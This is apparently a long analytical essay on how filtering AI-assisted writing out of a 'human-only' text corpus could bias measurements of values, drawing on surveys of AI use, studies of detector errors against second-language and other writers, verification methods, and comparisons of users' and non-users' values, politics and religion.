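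Novelists use AI even less for their prose. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists conducted between February and May 2025. A third used AI somewhere in their writing process, mainly to look up information, and about 8% used it to edit text written without AI. Most (87%) were "extremely negative" about AI writing even short sections of a novel. The fiction authors in Bernoff's survey were more divided. Almost half never used AI, but 23% used it daily.

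Communication professionals are the clearest counterexample. For *How Professionals and Students Use AI for Text and Communication* (2026), the Danish research centre TEXT recruited 155 speechwriters, copywriters, press advisers and similar professionals through a consulting firm in late 2025. Of these, 92% used AI at work and 49% used it for first drafts. A filter could therefore remove much of the writing by one group of professional writers and very little by another. Bernoff's respondents fall in between. About 38% of all the writing professionals in that survey, or 63% of those who used AI, at least sometimes had it generate text that they then edited.

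Public servants use generative AI a lot, but mostly for text that the public never sees. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Overall, 68% had used generative AI in their job, as had 59% of those in legislation and governance. Of the workers who had used it, over 70% used it to write emails and more than half used it to write or review reports. This could help explain why .gov pages contain so little AI text even though 70% of the American respondents had used generative AI. The 68% is probably too high for public servants in general, because the researchers recruited paid volunteers through Prolific and didn't weight the answers.

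None of these surveys covers lawyers or judges as a group, and fewer than 50 of Bernoff's respondents were mainly legal writers. It is therefore unclear whether court rules keep more legal prose free of AI assistance.

### Age, seniority and conviction

Writers who avoid AI at work can be younger than those who use it. In Bernoff's survey, non-users were on average three to five years younger than users. TEXT's communication professionals, whose average age was 50, were more likely to write first drafts with AI than the 364 Danish secondary-school students in the same study (49% against 32%). The student editors of *New University* work under one of the strictest AI bans.

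Within some occupations, younger people use AI more. Among UK journalists, 42% of those under 30 said they used it at least weekly, compared with 29% of those aged 50 and over. Among public servants, 77% of those under 30 had used generative AI, compared with 56% of those over 60. Within a newsroom or a ministry, where the employer's rules apply to everyone, a filter for human-only text could still favour older people because of their age.

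Senior staff sometimes use AI more than junior staff. UK journalists with the most managerial authority were three times as likely to use AI daily as those with limited editorial responsibility. Among public servants, 77% of those who supervised others used generative AI, compared with 62% of those who didn't. The Reuters Institute suggests that managers' uses may face fewer restrictions. If managers also use AI for writing they publish, a filter for human-only text would remove more of the writing by people who run organisations, many of whom are presumably older.

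Employers can also push writers towards AI. When Bernoff asked writers at companies and larger agencies whose decision it was that they should use AI for writing, two-thirds said it was their own, 19% said managers had suggested it and 14% said managers had required it.

Many writers who avoid AI do so without any rule. The novelists' hostility to AI-written passages is one example. In a survey of newsrooms in 86 countries, 52% of respondents named "cultural resistance or scepticism" as a barrier to wider use of AI, according to Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*. (The article is partner content, produced with the consultancy FT Strategies.)

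A ban on AI that everyone obeys may distort measurements of writers' values less than letting each writer choose. If a newspaper forbids AI drafting and its staff comply, a filter for human-only text keeps articles by people who like chatbots as well as by people who dislike them. When the choice is left to writers, the filter keeps mainly the work of those who dislike chatbots, who could also differ in other values, such as caring more about craft or being warier of change. A ban doesn't remove this problem completely, since keen users of AI might look for work elsewhere.

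### Broken rules and private writing

A rule against using AI is weak evidence that a particular text was written without it, because people can break the rule without saying so. In April 2026, the *New York Times* cut ties with a freelancer who admitted using AI to produce a book review, Futurism reports. After critics accused a contributor to the paper's "Modern Love" column of having a chatbot write an essay, she said she had used chatbots to develop and edit it. *New University* has dismissed people after its editors detected AI use, and it deleted two videos because AI had almost certainly written the scripts.

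Cases like these show that people break the rules, but not how often, because nobody hears about the breaches that editors miss. Even an admission may depend on someone asking. The financier Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed when a reporter called to ask about one of its sentences. "I write everything using AI now," he said. (Abu-Fadel doesn't report whether the *Journal* had a rule against this.)

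Heavy users may also see little reason to disclose their use. Only 25% of advanced users think writers should label text they produced with AI's help, compared with 91% of non-users, according to Bernoff's *What attitudes are different between AI users and nonusers?* (2025). Looking up background for a story ranked fourth among the tasks UK journalists said they used AI for themselves, but only eighth among the tasks they saw it used for at their outlet. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about this use.

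An undetected breach of a ban harms a corpus more than ordinary AI use does. If a compiler accepts every article from a newspaper with a ban, they will include the freelancer's AI-written review as unassisted text, and the ban will have added to contamination bias.

An organisation's official position on AI is a poor guide to what its staff do. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% of public servants had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. These figures don't measure rule-breaking, because an employer that hasn't adopted AI hasn't necessarily banned it.

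Workplace rules also don't apply to what people write at home. The *New York Times* policy covers only what freelancers submit to the paper, so a freelancer could have a chatbot write a blog, a charity appeal or a neighbourhood forum post without breaking it. All the main surveys described here are about writers' work, so none measures how often people under a ban use AI outside work.

Rules for contributors, however, can cover people who don't work for the publication. *New University* applies its ban to readers' letters, op-eds and poems. If the local newspaper did the same, its ban would cover letters by Ruth, the retiree, and any by Tomas, the student who drafts with a chatbot. Such a rule may be more useful for measuring values than one that covers only staff, because a letter to the editor usually gives its author's own view.

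### An institution's voice and an author's values

People barred from using generative AI at work can distort a corpus of human-only text even if their private values are ordinary, because much of what they write at work doesn't express those values. Suppose Hana has to refuse permission to replace the windows of a historic house, and her notice explains that the change would harm the traditional character of the street. She may think the rules are absurd and be happy to let the owner fit plastic windows, but a program that scores texts for values would probably rate her notice as supporting tradition. A colleague who agreed with the rules would have written much the same notice.

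If Hana's department publishes 500 such notices, they give a researcher little more than one point of view. Averaging each author's texts first doesn't solve this, because Hana's average would still reflect the department's view. Giving extra weight to authors of her age or education would only make the department's view count for more. Her residents' newsletter might have shown what she herself cares about, but a chatbot drafts it, so the filter removes it.

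Legal prose also may not always reflect its author's values. A defence lawyer argues for mercy because the client needs it, and might argue for severity after moving to the prosecution. A judge may have to apply a law they would have voted against. If court documents pass the filter more easily than other writing, the corpus would reflect the law and the conventions of legal argument along with people's values.

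How well journalism reflects its author's values depends on the type of article. A news report that quotes a bishop on the importance of family may score high for tradition even if the reporter disagrees. An unsigned editorial gives the newspaper's view, and *New University* warns readers not to take its editorials as the opinion of any editor or staff member. A signed column is much better evidence of its author's values. Wikipedia articles are among the worst evidence, since editors are supposed to keep their own opinions out of them. In a novel, a character may defend values that the author rejects.

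Institutional norms are worth studying, and they probably reflect the public's values to some extent, since voters choose the governments that make laws. But norms and values can change at different speeds. After an election, a new government might order its departments to write less about equality and more about security. If official pages made up a large part of a human-only corpus, a researcher comparing text from before and after the election could conclude that the public's values had changed, even if every citizen, including the civil servants who rewrote the pages, still cared about the same things.

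## Tests of whether human writing can be verified, and whose fails

A workplace ban on generative AI is weak evidence that any particular text was written without it, so anyone compiling a human-only corpus needs another way to check. They can run a detector, examine a record of the writing process, supervise the writing, or ask the author. These methods differ in what they can prove and in whose writing they exclude.

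### What a detector can prove

A detector requires nothing from the writer and can be run on texts published years ago. But a pass shows only that the wording doesn't resemble a chatbot's. A flag is also hard to contest. As Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, a detector can't produce evidence comparable to the copied source that a plagiarism checker can point to.

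Accuracy varies widely between detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. Each commercial detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78%, according to a summary by BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

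Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, The Decoder reported. In a smaller check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero also flagged none of the 200 human texts. A detector with a true error rate of about 0.6% could still make no errors in 495 passages, and even with an average that low, the rate could be much higher for a small group of writers.

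Experts did about as well as guessing when they sorted school essays into human and AI-written in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025). Their accuracy was between 45% and 53%, and they showed no significant bias against any group.

### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and four colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. They report that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but very few of the American ones.

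The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, which means a language model could easily predict each next word. People with a small English vocabulary tend to use common words, and many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI.

At least one current commercial detector seems to have largely overcome bias against second-language writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, GPTZero flagged almost nothing. It made no more mistakes on essays by international applicants, or by people who had taken an English test, than on other essays. But the researchers counted only essays that GPTZero classed as mainly AI-written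 with high confidence, and people who apply for a master's degree taught in English probably write English better than most second-language writers.

The bias persists in many freely available detectors. Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Most of the detectors flagged English learners more often than other pupils. The effect was substantial in four detectors, all of which were mediocre or poor at telling human essays from AI ones. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, gave learners and other pupils almost identical average scores.

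Other differences between pupils were less consistent. Gender and race had little effect on their own, though many detectors flagged non-White English learners much more than White ones. Most detectors flagged pupils from poorer families less often than others.

A detector can also be too inaccurate for bias to matter. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 academic manuscripts that non-native authors sent to an editing company, along with the edited versions. On the originals from 2018–2022, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for one that measures only how predictable the words are. RADAR, one of the better-known free detectors, flagged 88%. The study has no native speakers, so it can't show whether their writing would have been falsely flagged less often.

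Park and colleagues also found that human editing changed how many manuscripts the detectors flagged. After editors corrected the English, the share rose from 25% to 32% with one detector and fell from 17% to 8% with another. Whether a scientist's paper stays in a corpus could therefore depend on whether the scientist paid for an editor.

Even a detector with no bias against second-language wording may wrongly remove more second-language writing, because second-language scientists use AI more and much of that use may be light editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on published abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. If lightly edited text still counts as unassisted, all of those flags are false positives. People who write in their own language and translate the text with AI face a similar risk, though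 it's less clear that flagging their text is a mistake.

### Younger, neurodivergent and non-English writers

There is little evidence on age, and the largest test is hard to interpret. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on about 20,000 blog posts by people aged 13 to 48, and on an AI-written version of each post. It reports that one detector, Desklib, had a recall of 0.92 for teenagers and 0.80 for people in their forties. Recall is the share of one class of texts that a detector correctly identifies, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that class is the human posts or the AI ones.

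Which age group Desklib wrongly flagged more often depends on what recall refers to. If it refers to human posts, Desklib wrongly flagged 8% of teenagers' posts and 20% of those by people in their forties. If it refers to AI posts, the other published figures imply that Desklib wrongly flagged about 52% of teenagers' posts and 38% of the older group's. The oldest bloggers were 48, so the test doesn't measure how often detectors wrongly flag writing by retirees such as Ruth, who sends letters to her local newspaper.

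False accusations may also make young people less willing to have their writing checked or to volunteer it for a corpus. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among White or Latino ones. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and some of the accusations may have come from a teacher's hunch rather than a detector. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, one student described video meetings with teachers and school board members to explain how detectors work.

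The measured difference in how often detectors flag autistic writers is small. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words and dropped shorter ones, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Not everyone who posts in an autism forum is autistic, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The detector also dates from 2019 and looks for text by GPT-2, a much older model than those behind today's chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about current detectors.

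Most tests use English, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) uses 1,882 Russian documents. The human-written ones all date from before 2022. Kirichenko's own classifier, tested on authors it hadn't seen in training, wrongly flagged as AI-written 2.8% of all human texts, 4.1% of translations and 5.4% of formal academic prose. When trained without articles written for search-engine marketing, it flagged 52% of the formal prose. The rates would differ for a commercial detector, but formal prose had the higher error rate in nearly all of Kirichenko's tests.

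If this also holds for official prose, a detector would reduce the advantage that bans give to professional writers. Hana, the civil servant whose department bars chatbots, writes planning notices in fixed phrases and a fixed order, and a detector may flag them as AI-written for that reason.

### What uneven errors do to a corpus

Suppose two groups each contribute 1,000 unassisted texts, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the first group's and 8% of the second's. A corpus that excludes flagged texts would keep 990 from the first group and 920 from the second. The higher rate is realistic for some detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found false-positive rates of around 8% for some types of medical journal.

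The second group's texts account for 80 of the 90 mistakes. In a school that would be a serious injustice, but it only lowers the second group's share of the corpus from 50% to 48.2%. Errors as large as those from 2023 would have a much greater effect. If a detector wrongly flagged 61% of one group's texts and none of the other's, 390 texts from the flagged group would remain beside 1,000 from the other, and the flagged group's share would fall to 28%.

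Small differences in error rates matter much more if the compiler removes authors instead of individual texts. Suppose every author has published 20 texts and the compiler removes anyone with at least one flagged text. If errors are random, about 82% of authors remain at a 1% error rate, but only 19% at an 8% error rate. In practice, a detector probably misjudges authors with a certain style repeatedly. More than 19% of authors would then remain at the 8% rate, but those with that style could lose nearly all their writing, even if the compiler removed only individual texts.

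The 920 texts that remain also aren't a random sample of the second group. If the detector flags predictable wording, the corpus loses the people who write most plainly, and giving the other texts extra weight won't replace their writing.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-assisted. If 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-assisted, a detector at one setting might catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 900, leaving 891 human texts and 20 AI-assisted ones in the corpus. A stricter setting might catch 95 but wrongly flag 8%, leaving 828 human texts and 5 AI-assisted ones. The stricter setting lowers the share of AI-assisted texts in the corpus from 2.2% to 0.6%, but it removes 63 more human texts along with the 15 additional AI-assisted ones.

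In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) had chatbots answer open survey questions and measured how closely each respondent's answer resembled the nearest chatbot answer. Answers above a chosen similarity threshold are flagged as AI-generated, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Any flags on the 2021 answers, which predate ChatGPT, are presumably false positives.

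| Similarity needed for a flag | Answers from 2021 flagged | Answers from 2023–2024 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.16% | 2.12% |
| 0.85 | 0.31% | 4.30% |
| 0.80 | 1.56% | 5.46% |
| 0.75 | 6.07% | 6.68% |
| 0.70 | 11.04% | 9.66% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 flags another 3.3% of the recent answers and another 1.4% of the old ones. Lowering it again to 0.70 flags another 4.2% of the recent answers but another 9.5% of the old ones. The additional answers flagged at this step seem to be almost all human writing. The comparison is rough, because the old and recent surveys asked different questions and most of the recent answers came from a survey whose answers averaged only 14 words.

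Zhang and colleagues also asked chatbots whether an answer was AI-generated. Newer models did worse. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 6% of the 2021 answers, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 42%.

Jabarian and Imas propose a method for schools and employers, who mostly worry about false accusations. An institution first decides what rate of false accusations it can accept, called a policy cap, and then sets the detector's threshold to stay within it, even if more AI text gets through. Pangram was the only tool they tested that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

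A cap on a detector's average false-positive rate can still leave a corpus missing more of one group's writing than another's. Suppose a tenth of the texts come from second-language writers, and a detector wrongly flags 4.1% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The average is 0.5%, which meets a 0.5% cap, but the detector is 41 times as likely to remove a second-language writer's text. A compiler would need a separate cap for each group, which requires knowing who wrote the texts and having enough pre-2022 writing from each group to measure the errors.

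### Typing records and supervised writing

Some software records how a text was written by logging every keystroke, pause and deletion. People who compose as they type tend to pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) by Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS. These patterns are largely absent when someone pastes in or copies out a finished text. But *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out that keystroke timing shows that a person typed the words, not that the person thought of them.

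The main drawback is that the software has to be running from the first word. Requiring a log would therefore exclude Ruth's letters and nearly everything people have published since ChatGPT appeared. In future it would still exclude people who write by hand, dictate because a disability makes typing difficult, or type in a phone app that keeps no log.

Others may refuse to share a log of their typing, because it contains sentences they deleted and, for a reporter, may contain the names of sources. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) cites research that tried to identify people's emotional states from how they type. It proposes a cryptographic proof that would, in principle, let a writer show that a log passes a check without handing over the log. This might reassure some people, but only those willing to install the software and trust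 it. If people who value privacy or independence are the most likely to refuse, the corpus would under-represent those values.

Supervised writing gives the strongest evidence that a person wrote the text, provided the supervision works, because an examiner in the room can see that nobody is using a chatbot. Writers have to turn up at a set time, write for a fixed period and usually answer a set question, so few people do it unless they need a grade, a university place or a visa.

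Existing collections of test essays consist mostly of writing by young people and language learners. The 41,743 essays that Stowe and colleagues used were all by pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. A corpus of such essays would contain almost nothing by the older authors whom a human-only corpus supposedly favours.

A researcher could instead pay a random sample of adults to write under supervision. That would solve much of the problem of who takes part, though some people would still refuse. The text would resemble survey responses more than published writing, and people may express more respectable values when they know a researcher will read it.

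### Declarations and labels

The easiest test is to ask authors whether they used AI. Anyone can answer, even about an old text if they remember how they wrote it. But the answer only shows what the author claims.

Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme that, from 2023, required applicants to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero flagged as mainly AI-written. GPTZero had flagged almost no essays before ChatGPT, so few of these cases are likely to be mistakes. The true share of false declarations is probably higher, because the researchers didn't count essays that AI had only partly written.

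Applicants have a strong reason to use AI and to hide it. Someone who donates old blog posts to a research project has less to gain from lying, so 56% is probably far too high for a corpus of donated writing. Some donors will still forget that they used AI, or won't count a paragraph it rewrote as AI help.

Some groups make false declarations more often than others. In 2025, the detector flagged essays by 69% of international applicants and 39% of American ones, and younger applicants used AI more than older ones. A corpus that accepted every declaration would keep all these groups, but more of the young and international writing would be written by a chatbot. An honest writer who admits to having a chatbot fix some grammar might have a text excluded that was never AI-assisted.

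A label such as "written by a human" on a book or website is a declaration too, unless the issuer checks how the author worked. If a label costs money or requires membership of a professional body, established writers will have it more often than people who post on forums. The lack of an AI label is even weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, since Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI.

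### Who has to prove what

Someone compiling human-only text can remove texts shown to be AI-assisted, or keep only texts shown to be unassisted. Texts with unclear evidence stay in under the first rule and are left out under the second.

Even with detectors alone, the difference is visible. Russell and colleagues took 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 500 that it had classed as human, and ran GPTZero on all of them. Both detectors flagged 392 and both passed 490, and they disagreed about the remaining 118. A compiler who removes only what both detectors flag keeps 608 articles. One who keeps only what both detectors pass keeps 490. (The gap would be smaller in an ordinary sample of news, where far fewer than half the articles contain AI text.)

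The gap becomes very large when the required proof is a typing log or supervised writing, because most honest writers have neither. It can even reverse which group the corpus favours. In an invented example, a compiler has 100 texts by older people and 100 by younger people, and can identify every AI-assisted text.

| | Older authors | Younger authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 5 | 30 |
| Unassisted, with a log or supervision | 2 | 14 |
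| Unassisted, with no such proof | 93 | 56 |
| Kept if the compiler removes AI-assisted texts | 95 | 70 |
| Kept if the compiler requires proof | 2 | 14 |

Under the first rule, an older person's text is about 1.4 times as likely to stay as a younger person's. Under the second, a younger person's text is seven times as likely to stay, although younger people used AI six times as often. Whether human-only text over-represents older authors therefore depends partly on what the compiler accepts as verification. If passing a detector is enough, the two rules give similar results and older authors are probably over-represented. If the compiler requires a record of the writing process, students may be over-represented instead, because their schools and universities already supervise or log some of their writing.

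Proving one's own authorship is also harder than disputing it, as Kirichenko notes. Some AI companies could build a watermark into their chatbots' output, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a program can recognise. Finding the pattern is good evidence that a chatbot wrote the text, but Hao explains that its absence does not prove that a person wrote it, because many models add no watermark.

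A compiler could build a corpus under each rule and measure the same value in both. If the scores match, the burden of proof matters little for that value. If they differ, the cause could be AI-assisted text in the larger corpus or people missing from the smaller one, and the compiler couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

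## Surveys comparing the values of users and non-users

Filtering out AI-assisted text skews the measurement of a value only if the people who lose text differ on that value from the people who keep it. There is much less evidence on whether they differ than on who uses chatbots. Most surveys that compare users of generative AI with non-users ask what they think of AI, and opinions of AI are a poor guide to people's values. Someone may distrust AI because they care about tradition, think it is unfair to artists, or expect to lose their job to it.

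### Opinions about AI

Gallup's *AI* reports on a 2025 poll that asked US adults whether AI is just another in a long line of technological advances, or is very different from earlier technology and threatens to harm people. Among people who used generative AI daily, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. This gap of 36 percentage points is larger than the 27-point gap between users and non-users of voice assistants such as Siri.

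Age and gender don't seem to explain the gap, since Gallup found that most demographic groups were split about evenly.

The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes a YouGov survey of 1,061 UK adults in March 2025. Half of the frequent users saw generative AI as an opportunity for their jobs, compared with 17% of non-users, and 18% of frequent users saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 49% of non-users. Use was the factor most strongly linked to people's views, and even infrequent users were far more optimistic than non-users.

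Some of this probably reflects people's circumstances. In the same survey, 39% of people in administrative, sales and service jobs saw a threat, compared with 24% of professionals and managers. A call-centre worker and a manager could share the same values and still answer differently, because AI is more likely to replace the call-centre worker. Using AI may also change what people think of it, or people who already like it may be more likely to start using it.

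Opinions about AI can also change faster than values usually do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, 20 points more than in 2024. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains both changes.

The groups that use AI most do not always like it most. Americans under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, but they are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Removing young people's writing from a corpus could therefore make it more favourable to AI, even though removing users' writing would make it less favourable.

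A human-only corpus would be a bad source for measuring opinions about AI. In Gallup's poll, 49% of all adults called AI just another advance. In a corpus written only by people who never use generative AI, the figure would be about 35%, which is 14 points too low. The error for general values depends on how much users and non-users differ in those values, which these surveys didn't measure.

### Ten values in Germany

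*AI and values* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2024) reports an online survey of 1,025 German adults, conducted in March 2023 for the research institute CAIS. The sample was drawn at random from people who go online at least occasionally and weighted by age, gender and region. Respondents judged how well various descriptions fitted them, and the researchers used the answers to sort respondents by Schwartz's ten types of value. They then compared ChatGPT users with non-users and, separately, people who were positive about AI with people who were negative about it.

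| Value | What it means | People who rate it highly | ChatGPT users and non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | More positive about AI | Higher among users |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment | More positive about AI | Higher among users |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | More positive about AI | Higher among users |
| Achievement | Success through showing competence | More positive about AI | No difference reported |
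| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | More positive about AI | No major difference |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | More negative about AI | No major difference |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | No difference reported | Higher among non-users |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability | No difference reported | No difference reported |
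| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | No difference reported | No difference reported |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | No difference reported | No difference reported |

Based on these results, a corpus written mostly by non-users would overweight conformity and underweight excitement, pleasure and power. It would not clearly overweight tradition, although one might expect it to if the remaining authors are older.

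Tradition is another example of why opinions about AI can't substitute for measures of values. Germans who cared a lot about tradition were more negative about AI, but ChatGPT users and non-users rated tradition similarly. Someone who knew only that non-users and traditional people both dislike AI might wrongly conclude that non-users are much more traditional than users.

Kero and colleagues give the direction of each difference but not its size, which can be roughly estimated from the sample size. If a fifth of the respondents used ChatGPT and about half of all respondents rated a value highly, the shares of users and non-users who did so would have to differ by about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The four differences they found are therefore probably at least that large, and they could have missed smaller differences in tradition or benevolence.

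Surveys can also miss differences between users and non-users when opposite patterns among men and women cancel out. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, studied attitudes to ChatGPT among 472 people in Serbia. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for social order, tradition and obedience to authority. Men who scored higher on it had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women who scored higher had more positive ones. If use follows the same pattern, pooling men and women could hide a link between valuing tradition and use that exists in both groups. But the study measured attitudes, and the German survey shows that attitudes and use can differ.

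Age may explain some of the German differences. Young people used chatbots more than older people did, and they probably also care more about excitement and less about conformity. Weighting a sample by age makes it resemble the population, but it doesn't compare users and non-users of the same age, and Kero and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Weighting a corpus by age would remove the bias in conformity only if age explains the whole difference in conformity between users and non-users.

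The German survey also dates from only four months after ChatGPT's release, so its results are best read as a description of early adopters. People who like novelty would be among the first to try a new tool. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since the survey, to 44%, and many of the newer users presumably like novelty less.

The difference in conformity might last longer, because it could affect who follows rules about AI, though no survey has tested this. Suppose Hana, the civil servant whose department bars chatbots, has a colleague who ignores the ban. A perfect filter would keep Hana's text and remove her colleague's. Among people under the same rule, the corpus would keep more writing by those who dislike breaking rules.

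### Political party

Party is related to Schwartz's values, though it isn't one of them. For example, Borenstein and colleagues' Reddit scores for tradition were higher in more conservative US states. The data on party are also much better than the data on values.

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used data on American workers aged 25–65 from Gallup's panel. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans said they used AI at work daily or a few times a week, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in the second quarter of 2024. The question covered any kind of AI, so some of those counted may not use chatbots.

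The researchers assigned independents to the party they had most recently supported, and dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent. When they treated independents as a separate group, 26.3% of them used AI that often, a rate between those of the two parties.

Education explains most of the gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans. Over 2024 and 2025 together, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI often. After accounting for education, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. After accounting for age, gender, race, family, education, industry and occupation together, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use it often. So Democrats and Republicans with similar backgrounds and jobs use AI about equally.

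A human-only corpus could still be politically unbalanced. Suppose 40% of graduates and 15% of other workers use AI often, whatever their party, so that the difference between parties is zero after adjusting for education. In Bloom and Makridis's data, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans have a degree, so about 29% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans would use AI often. A filter that removed all writing by frequent users would keep the writing of about 71 of every 100 Democrats and 78 of every 100 Republicans.

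The remaining text would lean Republican, and a plain average over it would lean towards whatever values Republicans hold more strongly. That average would be the same whether Democrats' writing disappeared because of their politics or because of their degrees. The adjustment only helps to find a remedy. In this example, restoring graduates to their proper share of the corpus would also restore the balance between the parties.

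With the real figures, the shift toward Republicans is small. If a corpus began with writing by 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans and lost everyone who used AI at work at least a few times a week, 722 Democrats and 775 Republicans would remain. Republicans' share of the writers would rise from 50% to 51.8%.

Weighting would fix this only if the compiler knew the authors' education, which most web pages don't reveal. Weighting could also overcorrect. Among people with the same background and job, Republicans seem to use AI slightly more, so a corpus weighted by all those traits might lean slightly Democratic.

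How much of this applies to writing is uncertain, because drafting text wasn't among the ten uses of AI at work that the survey asked about. Among workers who used AI at least a few times a year, Democrats more often used it to generate ideas (49.7% against 41.7%), while Republicans more often used it when dealing with customers (22.1% against 14.5%). Messages to customers rarely become public, but people could use a chatbot's ideas in their own writing, which a filter would probably keep.

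Outside the United States, the pattern may not change steadily from left to right. The University of Exeter found that Conservative voters more often saw generative AI as an opportunity, while voters for Reform UK, a party further to the right, more often saw it as a threat. These are opinions about AI, so the two groups may not differ in how much they use it.

### Religion

Religion is closer to what Schwartz means by tradition. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six western European countries in November 2025. It counted people as users only if they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, so a "non-user" could still draft every email and blog post with ChatGPT.

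By this definition, users were more religious than non-users. Christians made up 59.3% of users and 54.3% of non-users, and Muslims 6.2% and 2.4%. People with no religion made up 27.8% of users and 35.9% of non-users.

The link with religion is weak. Calculated from the researchers' test results, it is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), compared with 0.44 for age and 0.26 for education.

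The pooled figures also exaggerate the difference within countries. The researchers aimed for about 200 users in each country, but the number of non-users ranged from 128 in the UK to 750 in France. Dutch people, about half of whom had no religion, made up a much larger share of the non-users than of the users, so the non-users as a whole looked less religious. Within each country, the share of people with no religion was lower among users than non-users by 19 percentage points in the UK, 10 in Germany, 7 in the United States and 3 in France. In Spain, Italy and the Netherlands, the difference was under 2 points. The average difference across the seven countries was about 5 points, compared with 8 in the pooled data.

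The British result looks odd. Christians made up 83% of the British users, most of whom were aged 25 to 34, and 65% of the non-users. How the panel recruited its British members may explain this gap better than religion does. Without the UK, the average gap falls to about 3 points.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues also found that, among the users, those with no religion had less favourable attitudes towards using chatbots for support and used them less. On a five-point scale combining attitudes and use, they averaged 3.50, compared with 3.85 for Christians. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education, social status and country.

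These results would matter for a human-only corpus only if religious people also had chatbots write more of what they publish, which the survey didn't measure. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that people who avoid chatbots are more religious than people who use them.

Together, the surveys leave it unclear how a filter would affect a score for tradition. The German survey found no major difference in tradition between users and non-users. American non-users are slightly more likely to be Republican, but the non-users in this survey are slightly less religious. A filter that favours older authors might still raise the score, but the evidence for that is about age and doesn't show that chatbot users are less traditional than non-users of the same age.

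### Personality

Personality traits describe how people tend to behave, while values describe what they think is important. The two can overlap. For example, someone who values power may also be willing to manipulate others to get it.

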